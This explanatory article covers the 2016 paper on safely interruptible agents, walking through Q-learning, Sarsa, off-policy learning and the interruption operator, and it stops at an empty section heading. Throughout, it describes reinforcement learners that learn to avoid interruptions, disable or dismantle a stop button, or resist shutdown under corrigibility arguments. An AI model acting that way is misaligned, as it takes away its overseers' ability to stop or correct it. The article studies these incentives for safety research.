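# Off-policy learning and the 2016 result on safely interruptible agents

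## What the 2016 paper asked and the reinforcement learning it assumes

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Suppose such a program controls a robot, and a person watching sometimes has to stop it. Each stop leaves the program with less reward than it would otherwise have collected. The program's data doesn't mark the stop as coming from outside the task, so the program may learn to keep the robot away from places where stops happen, or even to disable the stop button.

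In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked in *Safely Interruptible Agents* how to train a robot that learns neither to prevent such interruptions nor to seek them. Orseau was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, and was also a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Their paper appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, held in New York from 25 to 29 June that year.

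"Safely Interruptible Agents" claimed that Q-learning, a standard algorithm from 1989, is already safely interruptible, meaning that interruptions during training have no lasting effect on what it learns to do. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, is not safely interruptible, but a small change to its learning rule makes it so. The paper also considered an ideal agent that no computer could run, which learns to act optimally in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. A slightly modified version of that agent is also safely interruptible, though in a weaker sense, as an average over time.

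The 2016 paper calls an agent safely interruptible if, despite interruptions in training, its own rule for choosing actions becomes the best one for the task without interruptions. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) described the goal as an agent that has been interrupted but acts as though it will never be interrupted again. A press release from the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) gave the example of a Mars rover training on Earth. Whenever the rover strays out of bounds, engineers shut it down and put it back where it started. Nobody will do that on Mars, so the rover should not learn to rely on it.

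Orseau and Armstrong address a narrow problem. They assume that the designers have written the correct reward function for the task, and they worry that a person who steps in during training will spoil what the robot learns.

### A robot in a warehouse

The paper's example is a robot that can stay inside a warehouse and sort boxes, or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so the robot gets a larger reward for it. But it rains half the time, and if it rains while the robot is outside, a person shuts it down and brings it indoors. This gives the robot an unintended reason to stay inside and sort.

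The version below keeps the paper's story and spells out the steps. The reward for carrying is 2 instead of the paper's 1 because a trip takes two steps, and a reward of 1 would be less per step than the reward for sorting.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | Sort | 0.6 | Inside |
| Inside | Go out | 0 | Outside |
| Outside | Carry a box in | 2 | Inside |
| Outside | Stop and wait for a lift | 0 | Inside |

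A table like this describes a Markov decision process, or MDP: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, calls such a model "Markov" if the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each move in the warehouse has only one possible outcome, but most real tasks involve some chance. The robot does not start out with the table. It observes its state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state, but it is not told which action would have been best.

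The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each reward is multiplied by γ once for every step of delay, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Kaelbling and colleagues note that γ can be read as an interest rate, as the probability of living another step, or just as a mathematical trick that keeps an endless sum finite. With γ = 0.9, sorting forever is worth 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486 + … = 6.

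"Always sort" is an example of a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Another policy is to repeatedly go out and carry a box in. It earns 2 on every second step and is worth 9.47 when starting inside. It is the optimal policy because no other policy does better in this task.

The Q-value of an action in a given state is the discounted reward to expect from taking that action and following some given policy afterwards. If the robot behaves optimally afterwards, going out has a Q-value of 9.47, while sorting once more before going out has a Q-value of 0.6 + 0.9 × 9.47, or 9.13. Once the robot is outside, carrying has a Q-value of 10.53 and stopping has one of 8.53. A robot with the right Q-values doesn't need to plan ahead, because it can take the action with the highest Q-value in whatever state it is in.

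If rain causes half of all trips to end in a stop, the average reward per trip falls from 2 to 1. The value of making constant trips then falls from 9.47 to 4.74, so sorting, which is still worth 6, becomes the better policy.

Deleting the interrupted trips from the training data is a flawed repair, because it can make going out look better than it is. If the person steps in only on trips that are going badly, the deletions leave a record of good trips. Armstrong warned in the Future of Humanity Institute's press release that naive ideas of this sort change the agent's behaviour in unfortunate ways.

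The designer could also compensate the robot with extra reward for each stop, as Armstrong had proposed in 2015. In the warehouse, a reward of 2 per stop would make a stop as good as a delivered box, and the bias would disappear. With a smaller reward, the robot would still gain by dodging the person, and with a reward of 3, it would gain by provoking stops. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Armstrong co-wrote, proved something similar for an abstract agent with a shutdown button. The agent can have an incentive to keep people from pressing the button if the reward for shutdown is too low, or to make them press it if the reward is too high.

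In the 2016 paper, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour and use no compensatory rewards. Their approach relies on a distinction from ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Learning about one policy while following another

The robot has to estimate its Q-values from experience, and it gets no information about actions it never tries. Suppose the reward varies from box to box, and the first few boxes it carries happen to earn very little. Its estimate for going out will then be lower than its estimate for sorting. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it will keep sorting and never correct the mistake. The usual remedy is exploration, in which the robot sometimes takes a random action, say one time in ten.

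When a robot explores, the policy it follows can differ from the policy it evaluates. The behaviour policy produces the robot's actions while it gathers data, including the random ones. The target policy is the one whose value the robot is estimating, often the policy of always taking the best action. Off-policy learning estimates the value of a target policy from data that a different behaviour policy produced. On-policy learning estimates the value of the behaviour policy itself, including its exploratory actions. Q-learning is off-policy because it updates its estimates using the value of the best next action, whereas Sarsa is on-policy because it uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes.

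A person with a stop button also changes the behaviour policy. Once the robot is outside, half the time it carries a box in and half the time it stops. Going on trips under those conditions is worth 4.74, and an on-policy learner that keeps making them will correctly arrive at roughly that figure. With stops this frequent, the robot would collect more reward by sorting, so it will stay indoors once its estimates reflect this. An off-policy learner can use the same experience to estimate what trips are worth when nobody interferes. It arrives at 9.47, so it keeps going out.

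This depends on the robot's record showing each stop as the action "stop". If the record instead shows "carry" followed by a reward of 0, the off-policy learner, like the on-policy one, estimates an average reward of 1 for carrying and ends up indoors. The robot must also keep getting enough uninterrupted chances to carry a box, because it learns the value of carrying from those.

Q-learning's ability to do this was well known long before 2016. Kaelbling and colleagues called the algorithm "exploration insensitive" in their 1996 survey. Its values converge to the optimal ones however the agent behaves while it collects data, as long as it tries every action in every state often enough. At first sight, a person who keeps stopping the robot seems to change only how it behaves during that time, not the values it ends up learning.

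### Discovery or restatement

MIRI announced the paper as a new approach to corrigibility. Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept and assist correction, modification or shutdown by its operators. Soares and colleagues argue that an agent with almost any goal will by default achieve more of it by staying switched on and keeping that goal, so it has an incentive to resist being modified or shut down.

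Opinions of what the paper had achieved varied. MIRI's announcement described interruptibility as an attempt to formalise one piece of corrigibility. In its June 2016 newsletter, MIRI (2016) listed reports by BBC News, Newsweek and several others, and remarked that the coverage was often hyperbolic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher who also co-wrote the 2015 paper on corrigibility, called the 2016 paper groundbreaking in *Interruptibility* (2017), but said in the same entry that it does not solve the general problem of an AI that tries to keep people from switching it off. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports "little" progress since 2015 on defining useful and corrigible goals.

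The theorem about Q-learning can be read as a known fact under a new name. Q-learning finds the optimal policy whatever the behaviour policy is, within limits, and an interruption changes the behaviour policy, so Q-learning finds the optimal policy despite interruptions. A more generous reading is that nobody had connected this fact to stop buttons, and that finding the right definition was most of the work. Orseau and Armstrong state in their abstract that their proofs exploit off-policy learning. They list the treatment of interruptions as policies and the formal definition among their main contributions, alongside the results for particular algorithms.

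The result could be a discovery about corrigibility or a restatement of standard reinforcement learning theory, and the answer may depend on which sense of "new" is meant. This reference distinguishes those senses with four tests of its own, which come from neither the paper nor its critics.

1. Was the theorem already stated? An earlier theorem need not mention buttons or robots to count. It does need to cover the same algorithms under the same kind of disturbance, including stops that become more and more reliable as training goes on.

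2. Does it follow in a few lines from known theorems? This test takes the paper's definitions as given and asks how much mathematics is left to do. The answer could be different for Q-learning, for Sarsa and for the ideal agent, since only the first two live in small, well-behaved MDPs like the warehouse.

3. Did the formulation lead to results that the old one had not? A short proof can still be worth a lot if it gives other people a problem they can work on. What counts here is later work that needed the idea of an interruption, as opposed to work that cites the paper and then carries on with ordinary off-policy learning.

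4. Did it change what a reader could reasonably believe about shutdown? Before 2016 there was already an argument that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. Orseau and Armstrong present their ideal agent as a counterexample to that argument. The test is whether someone who found the argument convincing in 2015 had good reason to think differently after reading the proof.

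## What was known by 2000 about learning from actions the learner would not choose

The first two tests depend on what researchers had proved before anyone wrote about stop buttons. Most of the relevant work dates from 1989 to 2000 and concerns learners that explore, which means they keep taking actions they would not choose on their current estimates. A robot also takes such actions when somebody stops it.

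### The two update rules

Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table with one Q-value for each action in each state. After every step, the learner moves one entry of the table part of the way towards a target:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [target − old Q(s, a)]

Here s is the state the learner was in and a is the action it took there. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. The two algorithms differ only in the target, which combines the reward r, the discount factor γ and the next state s′:

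- Q-learning: target = r + γ × (the highest Q-value in s′)
- Sarsa: target = r + γ × (the Q-value of the action the learner actually takes in s′)

Sarsa's name lists what goes into its update: state, action, reward, state, action. Q-learning doesn't need the last item.

Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.5, and the next state offers two actions with Q-values of 2 and 0. The learner is exploring and takes the worse one. Q-learning's target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, while Sarsa's is 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. If the old entry was 1.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the same experience leads Q-learning to raise the entry to 1.55 and Sarsa to lower it to 1.45.

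If the learner had taken the better action, both targets would have been 2. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) point out in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that the Q-learning and Sarsa update rules are identical for a learner that never explores, because it always takes the action with the highest Q-value. The rules therefore differ only on steps where the learner takes an action with a lower Q-value.

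### The convergence theorem for Q-learning

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his 1989 doctoral thesis at the University of Cambridge. In Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025*, he recalls considering a family of possible algorithms before arriving at "the simplest method of all" and sketching a proof that it converges. Watkins and Dayan developed the sketch into a full proof in *Q-Learning* (1992).

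Their theorem applies to an MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. As the number of steps grows, every entry in the table converges to the optimal Q-value with probability 1, provided that four conditions hold:

1. The table has a separate entry for each action in each state.
2. The rewards have a fixed upper and lower limit.
3. The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
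4. For each entry, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

Learning rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet the fourth condition. Their sum is infinite, so the entry can reach the right value however wrong it was at the start. The sum of their squares is finite, so the effect of random variation in the rewards and transitions dies away. A constant rate of 0.1 would leave the entry fluctuating forever, and rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on would shrink so fast that the entry could get stuck short of the right value.

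Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that the third condition may look strong, but argue that no method could be guaranteed to find an optimal policy under a weaker one, because an action the learner stops trying might be better than it seemed.

The conditions allow the learner to follow its own estimates, act at random, or let somebody else choose its actions, as long as every action keeps coming up in every state. Watkins and Dayan note that a step need not begin in the state where the previous one ended, so the learner could work from records in shuffled order.

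Their proof explains this with an imaginary card game. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and learning rate from one step of the learner's experience, and the cards are stacked in order with the latest on top. To take an action in a given state, the player searches down through the deck for a card with that state and action. When she finds one, she tosses a biased coin whose probability of heads equals the learning rate on the card. On heads, she collects the card's reward, moves to its next state, and continues with the cards underneath. On tails, she throws the card away and keeps looking. If she reaches the bottom, the game ends and she receives the table's initial value for that state and action.

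Watkins and Dayan prove that the Q-values Q-learning has computed so far are exactly the values of playing the game optimally with the current deck. They also prove that as the deck grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real task. The Q-values must therefore approach the optimal ones for the real task.

The behaviour policy affects only how many cards there are for each state and action, not what happens on average after an action. A robot that stops on half its trips ends up with fewer cards for carrying boxes, but those cards still show what carrying a box leads to, provided the action written on each card is the one the robot carried out.

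Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1994), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, gave a more general argument. It relies on a property of Q-learning's target called contraction. Suppose the worst entry in the table is off by 10. The highest Q-value in the next state is then off by at most 10, so after discounting by 0.9 the average target is off by at most 9. Once the entries have moved close to their targets, the worst error is about 9, then about 8.1, and so on towards zero.

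This calculation doesn't use the learner's next action, because the target uses the highest Q-value in the next state whether or not the learner takes the corresponding action. In the conference version of the article, the random variation in rewards no longer has to stay within strict limits, but its variance must be limited. The underlying theorem also allows the learning rates to depend on everything that has happened so far. An entry that the learner doesn't update on a given step has a learning rate of zero for that step, so the choice of action can also depend on the past.

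That matters for stop buttons, since a person who decides when to stop a robot usually reacts to what it has just done. By the mid-1990s, the theory covered behaviour that changed over time and responded to events. It still required every action to be taken infinitely often in every state, and a person who intervenes very reliably could prevent that.

In their 1996 survey, Kaelbling and colleagues called Q-learning "exploration insensitive" because of this guarantee, but warned that it may converge quite slowly. They also described guarantees of eventual optimality as "reassuring, but useless in practical terms", because a learner that quickly reaches 99% of the best possible performance may be worth more than one that takes far longer to reach 100%.

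The guarantee also concerns only the Q-values, and not the reward that the learner collects while it is still exploring.

### When exploration changes which policy is best

A learner that keeps exploring for as long as it operates may have a different best policy from one that never explores.

The standard illustration is cliff walking. An agent must cross a grid from a start square to a goal square, and a cliff lies along the straight line between them. Every ordinary step has a reward of −1. A step into the cliff has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route that avoids the cliff runs along its edge. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and on one step in ten it explores by picking a direction at random.

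On the squares next to the cliff, one random move in four goes over the edge. An agent that moves at random one step in ten therefore has a 1 in 40 chance of falling on each step along the edge. The penalty for falling is 100, so this risk adds an average of 2.5 to the usual penalty of 1 per step. Walking one row further from the edge adds only two steps to the whole journey, one to move away and one to come back, so the detour is well worth taking for an agent that will keep exploring.

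Q-learning learns the values of the route along the cliff edge, which is optimal for an agent that never explores, but its exploratory moves keep taking it over the edge during training. Sarsa's values take those moves into account, so it learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid and collects more reward during training. If exploration gradually falls to zero, both algorithms end up following the edge.

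John (1994) pointed out in a one-page conference paper, *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal*, that the move with the highest optimal Q-value may not be the best one for a learner that must keep exploring. John proposed changing Q-learning's target to account for the exploration the learner would do.

Singh and colleagues credit both John and a 1998 textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto with identifying the interaction between exploration and optimal actions. They give this interaction as one of their reasons for studying on-policy learning, using the example of a robot in a dangerous environment. The robot must always keep exploring, and some of its exploratory actions will turn out badly. An on-policy learner takes those bad results into account and tends to avoid the places where exploring is most dangerous.

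Singh and colleagues give an MDP with three states and two actions, in which the best action in the middle state depends on how much the agent explores. They report the value of each action in that state with and without exploration. The corridor below is a reconstruction that reproduces all four values.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | Go left | 0 | Left end |
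| Middle | Go right | 0 | Right end |
| Left end | Go back | 15 | Middle |
| Left end | Push on left | −1 | Left end |
| Right end | Go back | 16 | Middle |
| Right end | Push on right | −5 | Right end |

The discount factor is 0.9. An agent that never explores should shuttle between the middle and the right end, which earns it 16 on every second step. Starting from the middle, this is worth 75.8. If the agent goes left on its first trip, it earns 15 instead of 16. That reward comes on the second step, so the missing point is discounted once and lowers the value by 0.9, to 74.9, which makes going right better.

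Now suppose the agent picks an action at random on half of its steps. There are only two actions, so half of those random picks match its preferred action, and overall it takes that action three quarters of the time. At each end of the corridor its preferred action is to go back, but a quarter of the time it pushes on instead, receives the penalty and has to try again.

The average reward per step at the right end is then ¾ × 16 − ¼ × 5 = 10.75. At the left end it is ¾ × 15 − ¼ × 1 = 11. The agent takes equally long, on average, to get back to the middle from either end, so the ends differ only in their average reward. Going left is now worth 58.8, against 58.6 for going right. With these rewards, going left is better when the agent explores on more than 40% of its steps.

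Q-learning would still arrive at 75.8 and 74.9 however much the agent explored, and it would still favour going right. Those values are correct for an agent that is about to stop exploring. But if the agent must keep exploring on half of its steps, favouring the right is worth only 58.1 from the middle, while favouring the left is worth 58.8. The loss is small, but Singh and colleagues note that the difference can be larger in other environments.

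The warehouse robot has the same problem, with a person's stops in place of random actions. An on-policy learner avoids both the right end of the corridor and going outside in the rain because bad things happen there when it can't act as it prefers. Singh and colleagues present this caution as an advantage, but in the 2016 paper it is a fault to be fixed. Whether the caution is useful depends on whether the unwanted actions will continue after training. A robot that will always explore is right to allow for its own random actions, but a Mars rover has no reason to allow for stops by engineers who will stay on Earth.

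### What Sarsa converges to

Singh and colleagues proved what Sarsa learns in the long run. As far as they knew, these were the first convergence results for any on-policy algorithm that learns how to act. The results cover both exploration that eventually fades and exploration that continues.

Sarsa converges to the same optimal Q-values as Q-learning if its exploration fades away. The learner must still try every action infinitely often in each state, but the probability that it takes any action other than the one that looks best must tend to zero. Singh and colleagues call this "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE. A learner can achieve it by exploring with probability 1/2 on its first visit to a state, 1/4 on its second, 1/6 on its third, and so on. These probabilities shrink to zero, but they add up to infinity, so the learner never stops exploring.

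The proof compares the two targets. Sarsa's target equals Q-learning's target minus a shortfall, which is γ times the gap between the highest Q-value in the next state and the Q-value of the action the learner takes there. In the worked step above, the gap was 2 and the shortfall was 1. When the learner takes the action with the highest Q-value, there is no shortfall. As worse actions become rarer, the average shortfall tends to zero, and in the limit Sarsa behaves like Q-learning. If something keeps forcing the learner to take worse actions, the average shortfall does not tend to zero. Orseau and Armstrong's negative result about Sarsa concerns such a case.

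If exploration continues forever, Sarsa converges to different values. Singh and colleagues consider learners that rank the actions in each state by Q-value and choose among the ranks with fixed probabilities. The agent in the corridor, for example, takes its first-ranked action with probability ¾ and its second-ranked action with probability ¼. Such a learner controls only how it ranks its actions. Ranking them by the values Sarsa converges to gives the best policy the learner can follow. Q-learning does not always find that policy, as the corridor shows.

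Singh and colleagues prove this by building a second MDP from the first. It has the same states, but its actions are rankings of the first MDP's actions. Taking the action "left first, right second" in the middle of the corridor means going left with probability ¾ and right with probability ¼. The reward for each ranking is the average over the actions it can lead to, so the figures of 11 and 10.75 above are rewards in the second MDP. An ordinary optimal policy for the second MDP is the best policy for a learner that has to keep exploring in the first.

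On-policy learning under permanent exploration therefore correctly solves a different task, one that includes the exploration. By 2000, a reader of this proof could have worked out that an on-policy robot that is regularly stopped would learn the best policy for a world that contains those stops. However, the exploration in the paper comes from the learner's own rule, and the probabilities attached to the ranks are the same in every state. A person with a button might intervene only outdoors, and more often as time goes on.

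The second case is also odd, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem requires the learning rate to shrink to zero while exploration continues, so the learner eventually keeps giving up reward to explore but can't learn anything from it.

### Exploration-sensitive MDPs

The result that Sarsa has a well-defined limit under permanent exploration relies on a theory that Michael Littman and Csaba Szepesvári, two of the 2000 paper's four authors, published in 1996. In an ordinary MDP, the value of a state is the highest Q-value of any action available there. Littman and Szepesvári asked what happens if some other summary of the Q-values replaces the highest one.

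The theory of generalised MDPs allows any summary of a state's Q-values that never changes by more than the largest change in any one of them. The highest Q-value has this property, and so do the lowest, the second highest, and any average with fixed weights. When the discount factor is below 1, the property guarantees exactly one consistent set of Q-values. The contraction argument for Q-learning then works much as before, because errors in the next state's value are still multiplied by the discount factor.

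An exploration-sensitive MDP is the special case in which the learner may use only certain policies. The value of a state is the highest average Q-value that a permitted policy can achieve there. In the worked step, the next state had Q-values of 2 and 0. If every permitted policy must give each action a probability of at least ¼, the best one gives the better action a probability of ¾, so the state is worth ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 0 = 1.5. In an ordinary MDP, the learner could always take the better action, and the state would be worth 2.

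By 2000 there were two established ways to treat actions that the learner would not choose. Q-learning could find the optimal values for a world without them, which suited a designer who regarded them as temporary. A designer who expected them to continue could include them in the definition of value and obtain the best policy for a learner that remains subject to them.

### Expected Sarsa

A third update rule links the other two. Sarsa's target depends on which action the learner happens to take next, so it jumps about even when nothing in the environment has changed. Expected Sarsa replaces the Q-value of that one action with an average over all the actions, weighted by how likely the policy is to take each of them:

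target = r + γ × (the average Q-value in s′, weighted by the policy's probabilities)

If the policy in the worked step takes the better action with probability ¾, Sarsa's target is 2 with probability ¾ and 1 with probability ¼. Expected Sarsa's target is always the probability-weighted average of these, 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75.

van Seijen, Van Hasselt and colleagues (2009), in *A theoretical and empirical analysis of Expected Sarsa*, proved that the rule converges under the same conditions as Sarsa and that its updates vary less. In an environment where each action has only one possible outcome, they don't vary at all, so the learner can use a learning rate of 1 and replace each old entry outright. They also reported significant advantages over both Sarsa and Q-learning in experiments across several domains.

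Expected Sarsa can average Q-values under any target policy, including one that the learner isn't following. If the learner is following the target policy, the algorithm is on-policy. If the target policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, that value gets all the weight and the rule becomes Q-learning. The target can also be the policy that the learner would follow if nobody interfered with it.

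John's 1994 rule was Expected Sarsa, although he called it Q-learning. Sutton and Barto did not know of his paper when they set the same rule as an exercise in the first edition of their textbook in 1998, nor did Van Seijen and colleagues when they published their analysis of the rule in 2009. Sutton and Barto have since credited John with introducing the algorithm.

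## How the paper turns an interruption into a change of policy

In the paper's version of the warehouse, carrying a box in earns 1 instead of 2. Since half of all trips end in a shutdown, a robot that treats shutdowns as part of the task learns that carrying earns only 0.5 per attempt on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting. Orseau and Armstrong draw the shutdown as an extra arrow in the diagram of the task, alongside the arrows for sorting and carrying.

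One way to avoid the bias is to hide the interruption from the robot. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposed a stop button that switches the robot's sensors and motors over to a simulation. The robot keeps working and collecting reward in the simulation while a person moves the real machine. This requires a simulation that the robot can't distinguish from the real world, and a way to hand back control without the robot losing any reward.

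Orseau and Armstrong change the robot's behaviour and leave its observations alone. During an interruption, the robot follows a policy chosen by someone else, but its data looks as if the robot had decided to follow that policy itself. The shutdown therefore counts as one of the robot's own actions, like a random exploratory move, rather than as a feature of the warehouse.

### The interruption operator

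An interruption scheme in the 2016 paper has three parts:

- The initiation function I takes the history so far, meaning all the agent's past actions and observations, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for whether an interruption should start. It might return 1 when the robot is at the edge of a cliff, or when an operator sends a signal by remote control.
- The bound θ is a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each time step. The actual probability of an interruption at step t is θₜ × I.
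- The interruption policy π^INT chooses the actions during an interruption. It might make the robot step back from the cliff or stop moving.

The interruption operator combines these with the agent's own policy π, called the base policy. The result is the interruptible policy, which the agent actually carries out. After a history h, it takes action a with probability

INT_θ(π)(a | h) = θₜ I(h) × π^INT(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) × π(a | h)

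Suppose the robot is outside in the rain, so I is 1, and θₜ is 0.9. The interruption policy always stops. The base policy carries a box 95% of the time and stops 5% of the time, because it is still exploring. The robot then stops with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905 and carries a box with probability 0.095. In dry weather, I is 0 and the robot follows its base policy.

Orseau and Armstrong point out that the scheme resembles "options", an existing framework in which an agent can hand control to a sub-policy for a while. They add the idea of using such a scheme for human intervention.

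People often stop a robot because of something it did several minutes ago. If the stop were part of the environment, the next state would depend on more than the current state and action, and the task would no longer be an MDP. Orseau and Armstrong note that treating the interruption as part of the policy avoids this problem, even if I depends on the past, because I then affects the policy and not the environment. In their results about MDPs, they let I depend only on the current state, mainly to simplify the proofs.

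The approach requires an interruption to consist of actions the robot could have taken itself, such as stepping back from a cliff. Being picked up and carried indoors isn't such an action, so it has to be treated as part of the environment, as what happens after the robot stops. A robot far from the door could then learn to stop because somebody will come and fetch it, even if it learns off-policy. The same applies to a Mars rover if the engineers carry it back to its starting point. If they drive it back by remote control, the return journey consists of the rover's own actions, so the problem doesn't arise.

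### A button that sometimes does nothing

Once a person has pressed the button, θ and *I* determine the probability that the agent follows the interruption policy. Both are part of the agent, so the designers can set them. In a remark after the definition, Orseau and Armstrong note that θ is not the probability that somebody presses the button. The paper puts no limit on how often people press it.

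With θ at 0.9, one press in ten has no effect, by design. The agent also makes a new random draw at every step, so during a long interruption it would return to its own policy on about one step in ten, which could be dangerous at the edge of a cliff.

The button press is still an event in the world, and the robot may be able to observe it. "Outside with the button pressed" can be a state like any other. An off-policy learner's Q-values for that state are the values of continuing the task from there.

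Armstrong had already used a deliberately unreliable button in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). He imagined a shutdown signal travelling along a wire, with a random event that very occasionally blocks it. The designers adjust the agent's goals so that it values both outcomes equally. Armstrong remarks that the chance of blocking could be zero, but that this might interfere with the agent's reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. The 2015 agent needed the blocked signal as a hypothetical case for comparison, whereas the 2016 agent needs the button to actually fail sometimes because it learns from those occasions.

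### The definition of safe interruptibility

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments, describes the aim as agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions". The formal definition instead compares how much reward two policies would collect if the interruptions ended now.

Let π\* be the optimal policy for the task without interruptions. Let Vₜ(ρ, π) be the expected discounted reward from following policy π from step t onwards, when policy ρ produced the history up to that point. A base policy π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function I and every interruption policy π^INT, there is a sequence θₜ that tends to 1 such that, with probability 1,

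Vₜ(INT_θ(π), π\*) − Vₜ(INT_θ(π), π) → 0

The definition compares the reward that the optimal policy and the agent's base policy would each collect if interruptions ceased at step t. Both policies start from the same history, which the agent produced while people were interrupting it. The agent is safely interruptible if the gap between the two rewards disappears as training goes on. The version for the ideal agent is weaker and requires only that the average gap over all steps so far tends to zero.

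Starting both policies from the same point matters in environments where some mistakes are permanent. If an interruption leaves a robot in a ditch, the definition compares the robot's policy with the best any policy could do from the ditch. It therefore doesn't count reward the agent loses during interruptions, or opportunities the interruptions destroy.

Safe interruptibility also permits some behaviour that an operator might not want. If disabling the button doesn't reduce the robot's expected reward, a policy that disables it can still be optimal, since Orseau and Armstrong break ties between equally good policies arbitrarily. A safely interruptible robot has no reason to seek out the button and disable it, but it might disable a button that is in its path. Armstrong had acknowledged a similar weakness in his 2015 proposal, in which an indifferent agent may dismantle the button if it needs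 the raw materials.

Orseau and Armstrong's definition deliberately excludes another candidate for the best policy, the interruptible policy that collects the most reward given that the interruptions will continue. For a constant θ, finding that policy means solving an exploration-sensitive MDP of the kind Littman and Szepesvári described in 1996. Orseau and Armstrong concede that it seems desirable for an agent to converge to it, but it keeps the robot indoors.

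The bound θ has to tend to 1. If it stayed at 0.5, half of all button presses would keep failing. If it could fall to 0, any agent that learned the task would pass the test by gradually ceasing to obey the button. But if θ × I equals 1 outside in the rain, the robot always stops there and never finds out what carrying a box in the rain is worth, so some interruptions have to fail while it is learning.

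Setting θ to 1 − 1/√n on the robot's nth visit to a state meets both requirements. The button then works 90% of the time on the hundredth visit and 99% of the time on the ten-thousandth, but the failure probabilities still add up to infinity, so the robot never stops getting uninterrupted steps.

An agent that already knows the optimal policy doesn't need these failures. Orseau and Armstrong prove that the optimal policy is safely interruptible for every θ, including a constant θ of 1. The proof takes one line because the two terms in the definition are identical for this policy.

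### Exploration in the same form

A learner that takes a random action with probability ε, and otherwise the action with the highest Q-value, is called ε-greedy. If π^uni is the uniform policy and π^max is the policy of taking the highest-valued action, the learner's policy is

π_ε(a | s) = ε × π^uni(a | s) + (1 − ε) × π^max(a | s)

The interruption operator becomes ε-greedy exploration when ε replaces θₜI, the uniform policy replaces the interruption policy, and the highest-valued action replaces the base policy. Orseau and Armstrong write the two mixtures in matching form in a proof about Sarsa. Their agents use ε-greedy exploration inside the base policy, with interruptions applied on top. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, also treat exploration noise and human intervention as cases of the same thing.

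The likeness extends well beyond random exploration. In a follow-up, Armstrong, in *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies*, proves that almost any behaviour policy is an interrupted version of the target policy. The only condition is that the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the target policy takes. It can then always be written as

(1 − θ) × target policy + θ × some other policy

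with θ below 1. For example, suppose the target policy carries a box 80% of the time and stops 20% of the time, while the behaviour policy carries 40% of the time and stops 60% of the time. Carrying is half as common under the behaviour policy, so 1 − θ is 0.5. Half of the target policy accounts for all of the carrying and for stopping 10% of the time. The remaining 50% is all stopping. The behaviour policy is therefore the target policy with a person stopping the robot half the time, even if no person was involved.

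The strongest reason to call the 2016 result a reframing is that the theorem Watkins and Dayan published in 1992 already covered every interruption with a fixed θ below 1, as long as the learner kept trying every action in every state. The 2016 paper treats such an interruption as a change of behaviour policy, and the theorem applies to every behaviour policy that meets this condition.

The remaining difference is the direction in which the mixture changes over time. Designers usually let exploration fade, so the learner's behaviour gets closer to its own best policy. With interruptions, the bound θ rises towards 1, so wherever I is 1 the robot's behaviour moves further from that policy. The learner has to work out the value of a policy it follows less and less often.

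### Which action the record shows

Treating an interruption as a change of policy has no effect unless the learner's data reflects the change. Suppose a robot makes a single choice and then the task ends. Going forward earns 1 and turning aside earns 0.6. Half the times the robot tries to go forward, a person makes it stop, which earns 0.

Over 100 attempts to go forward, the robot moves forward about 50 times and stops about 50 times. The data can show either the action the robot executed or the action it intended:

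| Action in the record | Value of forward | Value of stop | Value of turning aside | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | Forward |
| Intended | 0.5 | No data | 0.6 | Turn aside |

If the record lists executed actions, the 50 stops count towards "stop" and do not change the value of going forward. If it lists intended actions, the stops count towards "forward" and halve its value.

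Whether the learner is on-policy or off-policy has no effect here. The task ends after one step, so there is no next state, and the target for both Q-learning and Sarsa is the reward. The difference comes entirely from the record. Off-policy learning matters in longer tasks, where the value of an action also depends on what the robot does afterwards.

Langlois and Everitt make the convention explicit in their version of Q-learning. The agent supplies a policy, observes which action was taken, and updates the Q-value for that action. They explain that if the agent instead observed the action as it was before the change, the change would become part of the environment's transitions, and Q-learning would learn to account for it.

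Sometimes a designer wants the robot to allow for being stopped. Suppose nobody interferes with the robot, but a worn wheel stops it on half of its attempts to go forward, and the rewards are the same as before. If the wheel will still be worn after training, going forward really is worth 0.5 and the robot should turn aside. The designers can't tell from the numbers alone whether the robot should allow for the stops or ignore them. They have to decide, and they express the decision through the action they record.

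### Compensating the agent

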